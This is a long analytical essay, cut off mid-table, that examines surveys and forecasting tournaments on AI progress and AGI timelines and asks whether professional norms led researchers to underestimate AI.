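These forecasters had a financial reason to be honest. Hypermind typically pays under a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters earn the most, on average, by stating the probability they believe. One such rule deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks an event is 30% likely expects to lose 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, if she says 30%. If she says 10% because it sounds more sober, she expects to lose 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 ×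 0.1², or 0.25.

The payments were small, at about $20 per forecast, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. Steinhardt had therefore also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, for a forecast without those limits. Progress was faster than they expected too, since the score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

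Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues, yet in 2021 he was astonished that the forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025. His group had created the test, and at least one person had told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

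If he was right, outsiders had forecast better than researchers in the field, as the argument from norms implies. But nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts in advance, so the evidence is one researcher's reaction and his impression of his colleagues. The result has since been used as evidence against researchers anyway. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024), reported that "researchers" had predicted the 12%.

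A year later Steinhardt had changed his mind. He had published his own forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell well within his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself and Metaculus's crowd first among the forecasters he could compare, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament, then the superforecasters in that tournament, and Hypermind last. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions.

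The ranking rests on only two benchmarks, and part of it was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt judged its participants against Metaculus's predictions for 2024. Still, the experts now looked better than the generalists. He guessed that this was partly because experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right, and partly because they had made an effort. These experts had given formal numbers, with a small reward for accuracy, whereas a year earlier he had relied on hallway conversations.

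That difference matters for the argument about norms, because much of the evidence for the field's scepticism also consists of casual remarks. Researchers may sound more sceptical in casual conversation than they are when they work out a number. They might be protecting their reputations, or they might not have thought about the question yet.

Open Philanthropy's review of Metaculus's AI forecasts cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts tended to predict faster progress than occurred.

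### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The tournament Steinhardt used was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast in four stages and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

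By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
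| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. If professional norms were the main cause of underestimation, the superforecasters should have been more accurate than the experts, because they had no standing in machine learning to lose and were experienced at setting aside what people want to hear.

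The experts did better on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. On green technology, the experts were further off because they were more optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. A norm of playing down one's own field would have made the experts less optimistic than the superforecasters.

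The AI experts in the tournament had agreed to spend months forecasting threats to humanity, so they probably took advanced AI more seriously than most respondents to AI Impacts' surveys. The comparison shows that outsiders could make larger errors than some insiders, but it cannot show how the field as a whole would have done, because these experts were not a random sample of machine learning researchers.

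### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, asking the same people for new forecasts every month or so. It reports that the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Computer scientists do not give lower forecasts than economists or policy specialists. We would expect them to if their field still had a norm against expecting too much of AI. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question about AI progress and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from the experts on 69% of forecasts, and usually expected less progress where the two differed. The public expected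 less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts.

Few of the panel's questions have final answers yet, but several early results were ahead of the forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of them.

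In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic.

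The panel was also too cautious about mathematics, though less so than AI Impacts' respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. OpenAI claimed such a solution about a year later. The machine learning researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given the equivalent of a little over 2% a year for AI solving an open problem, but their question ruled out human help, which makes the task harder.

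People in several professions therefore kept underestimating AI progress even after forecasting rapid progress had become respectable. The old norm against such forecasts cannot explain those later errors, though it might have contributed to the earlier ones.

#### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP uses a demanding definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

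In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, and their median date is 2047.

Removing the condition makes the experts' date later. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the experts' 50% and 75% dates puts that in about 2057.

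Machine learning researchers had already forecast 2042 in December 2024, and their target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), includes physical work. The two surveys define their targets and combine their answers differently, so the size of the gap between their forecasts means little. But outsiders were not forecasting an early date that researchers were too embarrassed to give.

LEAP also shows how the same people's forecasts changed over time, which the AI Impacts surveys mostly cannot do. In the summer of 2025 and again the next spring, panellists forecast how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which is about where the experts had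 started. Most individuals barely changed their forecasts. Among those who changed theirs by more than one level, 11 lowered their forecast for every 15 who raised it.

### People who already expected AGI soon

Some groups have the opposite norm, and treat short AGI timelines as normal and long ones as naive. Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media to forecast the year ahead. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Most said they had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed their forecasts together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

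| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. They covered only a year, and OpenAI had just announced o3, which made a large jump on FrontierMath. Even so, forecasters who were this confident about AI expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

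Epoch also split the forecasters by when they expected HLMI. Those who said 2030 or earlier predicted higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates, but were slightly less accurate, by a margin small enough to be chance. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid progress on them and still think AGI is far off. In the 2022 tournament, too, people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their views on long-term risks. How well someone forecast MATH scores is therefore weak evidence of how good their AGI forecast is.

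The best-known forecast that was too fast is AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems begin to automate AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario's progress took about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario described the course of events its writers thought was the single most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

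Todd's October 2026 review compares how all these groups did over the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders came closest and were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

"Slightly" understates the difference, since 18 months is three times as long as six. Company leaders also made some forecasts that were badly wrong. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Other statements are hard to score because they are vague, such as the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

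Todd has a stake in the result. He sits on the LEAP panel, and critics had accused him of falling for company hype when he argued for AGI by 2030. He reports his own wrong forecasts, most of which also underestimated progress. But progress was unusually fast in the period he is judging, so anyone inclined to predict early dates would look good.

The leaders' success is also hard to use as evidence about norms. They could see unreleased models that other forecasters could not, and investors rewarded them for optimism. Either could have made their predictions more accurate.

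### Did the outsiders just copy the experts?

If outsiders based their forecasts on what researchers said, they would have picked up researchers' errors as well as their knowledge. This is a serious worry for AGI dates because anyone on the LEAP panel could look up the AI Impacts results. The dates of 2047 and 2050 are therefore not independent evidence that AGI is that far away.

This objection applies less to Steinhardt's contest. In 2021 no survey had asked researchers what score AI would reach on MATH, so forecasters had no expert number to copy. Steinhardt was the obvious authority, and he expected less progress than they did. They may have absorbed a general impression that language models were bad at mathematics, but that impression was correct, since the best score was 6.9%.

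Copying doesn't explain the 2022 tournament well either. The superforecasters spent months arguing with experts who expected faster progress, and would have forecast more accurately if they had deferred to those experts. They may have deferred to the more sceptical field outside the tournament instead, but the tournament rewarded accuracy and the experts in it were giving them reasons to expect faster progress.

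The reasons forecasters gave were mostly mundane. Epoch read the few dozen written explanations in the AI Digest survey and found that people who underestimated Cybench had often said the test was hard without extending the existing trend. Todd says he set his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, and the faster one continued. A commenter on Steinhardt's results noted that scores on an earlier language test, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, so a jump like the one on MATH had a precedent. People seldom write down that they chose a number to look respectable, but these mistakes alone are enough to make forecasts too late.

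Carefully extending trends could still produce a late date for AGI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when developers would be able to afford it. Unlike the researchers Gwern was criticising, she took scaling seriously, and she did not derive her date from their opinions. Her forecast was still centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now judges that about twenty years too late, even though most of her assumptions held up.

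Cotra moved her date to 2040 in 2022, when AI Impacts' respondents still gave 2060. She is one person, and her target was not identical to HLMI, but her revision shows that someone outside the field who followed the evidence on computing power could change a forecast substantially before most researchers did.

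## Did the field dismiss AGI with confidence before 2023?

Cotra calculated a late date for AGI, and nobody accuses her of dismissing it. Critics are harsher on machine learning researchers, whom they accuse of confidently dismissing AGI until ChatGPT made that impossible. "Dismissed" can mean that a researcher's 50% date was late, that she gave almost no chance to an early date, or that she refused to discuss the matter. A researcher might do only one of these. For example, she could expect AGI in 2090 and spend her career preparing for it, or privately expect it in 2035 and refuse to discuss it.

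Some of the people most worried about AI expected HLMI relatively late. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of research on the danger wrote that they both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted the research to start soon because they thought it would take several decades.

### What prominent researchers said in public

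In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was refusing to take up the problem because he thought it was too early to spend effort on it. His comparison is consistent with someone building dangerous AI one day, just as people may one day live on Mars, and it gives only a vague idea of how far off he thought AGI was.

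In 2016, a panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) went further and said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, the statement Russell objected to. Taken literally, the statement implies a low probability of such robots by any date. But the panel was contrasting real AI with the robots in films, in a report mostly about uses of AI up to 2030. It might not have said the same about software that could do most people's jobs.

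Such remarks were common enough to produce a literature about them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classified the types of scepticism about AI risk, compared them with other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggested ways to reduce them, at least among AI researchers. We can't tell from such a survey of arguments how many researchers accepted them, because people with no firm opinion seldom say anything quotable.

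### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had sat on the AI100 panel, thought that alarming press coverage owed too much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*. He also objected that Bostrom's data about when human-level AI would arrive came from opinion surveys. So in 2016 Etzioni ran his own survey, asking Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are mostly senior researchers, when they thought superintelligence would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

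AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty people replied, 41% of those he asked:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

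The 20 people who answered "never" count as confident dismissers, at least of superintelligence. The 54 who answered "more than 25 years" are harder to classify, because that answer covers everything from 2042 onwards. In December 2024, after forecasts had shortened, AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. A Fellow who held that view in 2016 would have had to answer "more than 25 years" for HLMI, and even more so for superintelligence, which is harder to achieve. Etzioni's poll therefore can't distinguish the view the field supposedly had to abandon from the one that replaced it.

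The Fellows also had to pick a single answer in the poll instead of giving probabilities. Even if all 80 had thought there was a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years, they could all have picked a later answer, leaving the first row at 0%.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the book was influential because of its explanation of the danger, not its dates, and that Etzioni had ignored this. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, they also criticised the design of Etzioni's poll and called his interpretation misleading. They found his results similar to Müller and Bostrom's. Etzioni responded constructively and apologised.

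Müller and Bostrom's experts gave HLMI even odds by about 2040, which was 24 years away in 2016. Anyone who agreed with them, and thought superintelligence would take a few years longer, belonged in the "more than 25 years" group. The 2016 AI Impacts respondents expected a longer delay between HLMI and superintelligence. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents' median answer was a 10% chance of AI being vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 50% chance after 30 years.

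A decade later, researchers gave very different answers to a similar question. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says 12.7% thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years and 3.9% thought AGI could not be built. The poll is small and its respondents are not AAAI Fellows, so it only roughly shows how much opinion has changed.

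### What researchers answered anonymously

In the confidential 2016 survey, researchers gave HLMI an average 10% chance of arriving within nine years, which differs from the public statements. Grace and colleagues report that they gave even full automation of labour a 10% chance within 20 years. Researchers who gave those odds were not dismissing the possibility, just as engineers who gave a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing within nine years would not be dismissing the danger.

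Writing in Nautilus, the philosopher Toby Ord took the 2016 survey to mean that experts saw AGI as plausible within a decade, rather than as an impossible dream. That is a fair description of the average, but an average can hide a great deal of confident dismissal. Suppose a share *s* of respondents gave HLMI no more than a 1% chance by some date, and everyone else was certain it would arrive by then. The average chance would be at most

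0.01*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 − 0.99*s*

For 2025 the average was 10%, so *s* could have been as high as 91%. In principle, nine out of ten respondents could have all but ruled out HLMI by 2025 while a few enthusiasts accounted for the whole 10%. For 2061 the average was 50%, so *s* could not have been more than 51%, which means that at most about half the respondents could have all but ruled out HLMI by then.

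The real shares must have been lower, because few people are certain that HLMI will arrive by a given date. Etzioni's 25% is the closest figure to a direct count of people who confidently dismissed AGI, though it comes from a different group and concerns superintelligence. Between a quarter and a half of the field might have been confident that AGI was very far off, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure. The rest gave it a serious chance within their own or their children's lifetimes.

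Prominent researchers might have been more dismissive than others, which would explain why their public statements sound so different from the survey answers. Grace and colleagues found no sign of this in 2016 or 2023 when they compared respondents by seniority and citations. But probably few respondents were as well known as Ng, so the best-known researchers may still have been more dismissive.

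The anonymous answers also differed from Ng's view about what to work on. In 2016, 48% of respondents thought society should give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% thought it should give less. By 2023, the share wanting more had risen to 70%. Grace and colleagues also described to respondents Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, a view Ng could have agreed with.

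The survey evidence therefore shows that the average forecast date was late, but some people who were very worried also gave late dates. It doesn't support the claim that the field as a whole gave early AGI almost no chance, though a sizeable minority may have done so. It is weakest as evidence of refusal to discuss AGI, because a survey records only the people who agree to answer. In 2016, 79% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't respond, most of them probably because they were busy.

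One question from 2023 does come close to measuring this dismissal. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues report that 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". So even after the largest forecast revision in the series, more than half of these researchers still attributed such concerns largely to misunderstanding, an attitude that critics associate with forecasts of a late arrival.

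### From timing to danger

The headline of Etzioni's article was about whether superintelligence was a threat, but in his poll he asked only when it would arrive. People who cite the shortening forecasts today often also draw conclusions about danger from timing, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that because researchers were wrong about when AGI would come, nobody should trust them when they say it will probably be safe.

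AI Impacts asked about danger separately. It asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to estimate how likely its long-run effect on humanity is to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A version of this second question covered only cases where people are unable to control advanced AI. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio and the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues.

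| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad effect: median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| The same: mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| AI causes extinction or similar: median | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| The same: mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Loss of control causes extinction or similar: median | – | 10% | 10% | – |
| The same: mean | – | 20.5% | 19.4% | – |

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but none of the median risk estimates changed. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad effect fell from 48% to 38%. The following year, the date moved only five years, but the median for the general extinction question doubled.

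That doubling probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. In 2023 that share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording. In 2024 it was 51% across three versions of the question combined, according to Portfolio. The mean for the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

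There is no reason for the dates and the risk answers to move together, because the question about HLMI's effects assumes that HLMI exists. A respondent can bring her date forward by decades without changing her risk answer. A timing error does affect the chance of a catastrophe before a given year, but only in proportion to the change in the chance of HLMI by that year. If the chance of HLMI by 2060 rises from 50% to 60%, and HLMI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe whenever it arrives, the risk from HLMI built by 2060 rises from 2.5% to 3%.

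Timing would matter more if safety depended on how long people had to prepare, as the two advocates argued in 2014. A researcher who accepted their argument should have raised her estimate of the risk in 2023, because losing 13 years of preparation would make a bad outcome more likely. The unchanged medians suggest that most respondents either did not accept the argument or did not connect the two questions. Many were probably improvising, and 5% is a convenient answer for someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out.

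Even so, this gives critics a legitimate complaint about how the researchers reasoned, but it doesn't show whether the risk estimate is too high or too low. Someone who underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics might also have underestimated how quickly people would learn to control it. The field had never confidently said that AI was safe, since in 2016 the typical respondent already gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

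### What researchers worry about most

The largest survey of AI researchers found less alarm. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses that their team at University College London collected in June and July 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or lost jobs (7%), and 5% named hype. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said that the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced.

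O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. They also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future. Asking for probabilities, they argue, hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Grace replies that rough guesses are still informative, because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

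She also considers the UCL survey's methods weaker, and puts its response rate at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of their 99,516 invitations. They didn't pay participants, and their sample included people who apply AI in other sciences or study it as social scientists. These differences could account for some of the contrast with AI Impacts' results.

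The questions differ even more than the samples. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, or think that the benefits outweigh the risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those respondents still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

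It is still odd that 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry in the summer of 2024, while about half of AI Impacts' respondents gave it at least a 10% chance that December. Most people who believed they had a one-in-ten chance of dying in a disaster would probably worry about it more than about hype. Some respondents may have imagined a disaster too distant to trouble them. Others may have given a probability because the survey asked for one, and then not thought about it further.

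## Is there evidence that group norms shaped the forecasts?

A researcher whose colleagues all say AGI is far off may come to believe it because she trusts them. She may also say it herself because she is afraid of looking foolish, or because she has misjudged what they really think. Each of these would show up differently in the forecasts.

### How colleagues can change a forecast

Sensible people can all make the same mistake just by trusting one another's judgment. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, using a model three of them published in 1992. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to treat AGI as near or far off, and both views start out equally likely to be right. Each researcher has a private hint, perhaps from her own experiments, that is right 55% of the time. She can see earlier researchers' decisions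 but not their hints.

- The first researcher follows her hint. Say it points to "far off".
- The second says "far off" if his hint agrees. If it doesn't, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
- If both have said "far off", the third should say so too, even if her own hint points the other way. Her hint cancels the first researcher's, and the second researcher's decision still makes "far off" a little more likely.
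- The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have said "far off" in any case. He is in the position she was in and does the same, and so does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade. If each hint is right with probability *p*, the cascade settles on the right answer with probability

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

For *p* = 0.55, the group is right 56.6% of the time and wrong 43.4% of the time, as Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) calculate in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. Someone who ignored everyone else would be wrong 45% of the time. If 1,000 people each voted according to their own hint, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time, but in a cascade almost all of the hints stay private.

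A modest piece of public news can overturn a consensus of this kind, however long it has lasted, because everyone in it knows that it rests on little more than one or two hints. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with groups that punish dissent, where a consensus is much harder to overturn.

Cascades also depend on people having only a few options. When people can choose any number, those with slightly different private information usually choose slightly different numbers, and others can learn from the differences. A cascade is therefore a better model of whether researchers work on AGI or mention it in a talk than of the years they give in a survey. But if researchers hear from one another only that AGI is "far off", they may all start from the same mistaken impression and still give widely different dates.

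People can also copy one another without learning anything. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models investment managers who care about how able they look. Able managers tend to see the same thing, and the rest see noise. Suppose half of all forecasters are able, two able ones always reach the same view, and any other pair agrees half the time. An audience that takes both views at face value will think a forecaster 60% likely to be able if she agrees with the person who spoke before her, but only 33% likely if she disagrees. Once the audience realises that she would have agreed whatever she thought, agreeing no longer improves its opinion of her, though disagreeing can still lower it.

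In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the audience eventually sees whether the investment paid off. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers may herd even if able managers don't receive the same information. An early opinion makes one outcome look likelier, and a manager whose employer will judge her by the outcome has a reason to agree with that opinion. However, nobody can check a forecast for 2061 within most of the forecasters' careers, so an audience may have little else to judge them by than their agreement with respected colleagues.

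If researchers feared for their reputations, we would expect them to sound more sceptical in public than in confidence. The confidential 2016 answers were less dismissive than the best-known public remarks, but few respondents were as prominent as the people who made those remarks.

Yudkowsky blamed pluralistic ignorance for the calm about AGI. If it kept the forecasts late, we would expect researchers to have overestimated how dismissive their colleagues were.

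### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

A few months before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues came close to testing this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years.

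| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| NLP should draw more on related sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 51% | 49% |

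The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Researchers overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling, whereas Yudkowsky's explanation requires them to have underestimated it. A researcher who wanted to fit in with what she thought her colleagues believed would have tried to sound more enthusiastic about scaling.

The NLP researchers surveyed by Michael and colleagues were about right when they guessed how many of their peers would agree with two statements about AGI. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that understanding the potential development of AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards it. Michael and colleagues did not ask for dates, so researchers could still have misjudged when their peers expected AGI.

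The survey's answer format exaggerates some of the gaps. Respondents guessed by picking one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. Someone with no idea would probably pick the middle range, which pulls every average towards 50%. That explains part of the difference between 17% and 47%, but not the answers about linguistic structure. Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require systems to represent the structure of language explicitly, as linguists do. If people had merely been unsure how many colleagues agreed, their average guess would have been close to 50%. It was below 40%, so they did underestimate how many colleagues doubted that scale was enough.

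Michael and colleagues suspect that public debate misled respondents about their peers' views, because people who argue loudly online seem more typical than they are. Their sample has a similar problem, since it covers only about 5% of eligible researchers, 58% of respondents were in the United States, and more than a third found the survey through Twitter. The respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors.

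The survey also counts against the idea that researchers were only pretending to be sceptical about scaling. In an online questionnaire, with no colleagues listening, 83% of those who took a side rejected the strong claim for scaling. They may have picked up that view from teachers or colleagues, but by then they seem to have held it sincerely. This is weaker evidence about 2016, because by 2022 some of the most celebrated work in the field came from companies building very large models.

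### A habit of understating results

Researchers can also mislead one another through what they publish. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that NLP researchers had become so wary of hype that they often made AI systems sound less capable than they were. Bowman, who also worked on the 2022 survey, took his examples from published papers.

In 2017, for instance, two researchers showed that small additions to a passage could fool the reading systems of the time but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of the test. By 2019, a newer type of model scored 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in current systems.

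Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing the behaviour of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one set of Winograd schemas, the puzzles about pronouns that one of Yudkowsky's panellists had expected AI to find hard. A later model, DeBERTa, got 96% of them right.

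Some of this is innocent, since careful analysis takes time and older models make it easier to reproduce earlier findings. But Bowman also notes that peer reviewers already catch many exaggerated claims, and he urges them to hold negative claims to the same standard. He adds that researchers worried about harmful uses of AI may be tempted to stress its limits to discourage companies from using it.

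This is the best direct evidence that the field's habits favoured pessimism. But Bowman chose his cases to illustrate the problem and did not measure how common it was. He also says that hype was still widespread in research papers.

The effect on AGI forecasts could have been small. A researcher who got her picture of AI from papers about three-year-old models, but judged the pace of progress correctly, would give a date about three years too late. Her error would be much larger if she took those models' failures as permanent limits of the whole approach. Some of the papers Bowman criticises encouraged that mistake by citing a philosophical argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, as though it showed what such models could not do.

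Underclaiming could therefore have made forecasts too late even if every forecaster was honest and thought independently, because the evidence they read was already slanted. The last step of the five-step argument treats group norms and a researcher's own judgement as alternatives, but here a norm would have affected forecasts by influencing that judgement.

### How much researchers disagreed

Grace and colleagues describe the variation between researchers' individual HLMI forecasts in 2016 as large. If researchers had been fitting their forecasts to one another's, the forecasts should have clustered. Answers to related questions were similarly scattered. The middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25% for the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of HLMI, and from 5% to 50% for the chance of an explosive acceleration in technology over the same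 two years.

The wide spread of forecasts rules out a strong pull towards a single number, but not a weaker one. If all respondents gave the group's average half the weight in their own forecasts, the spread would halve, but we couldn't detect this because nobody knows how wide it would otherwise have been. Many respondents were also improvising, which adds noise and could hide a shared bias.

The regional differences are more informative. HLMI forecasts differed by 44 years between respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America. The gap was wider between the two countries with the most respondents, with a median of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Both groups published at the same two conferences, so it is hard to think of evidence about AI that only one group had. Something in their education or culture probably affected their answers.

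That is a social influence, but it doesn't look like a norm of the whole field. It might be a norm of North American universities. In that case we would expect the gap to be wide for AGI, which it was embarrassing to take too seriously, and narrow for ordinary jobs:

| Years until automation, asked in 2016 | Asia | North America | Ratio |
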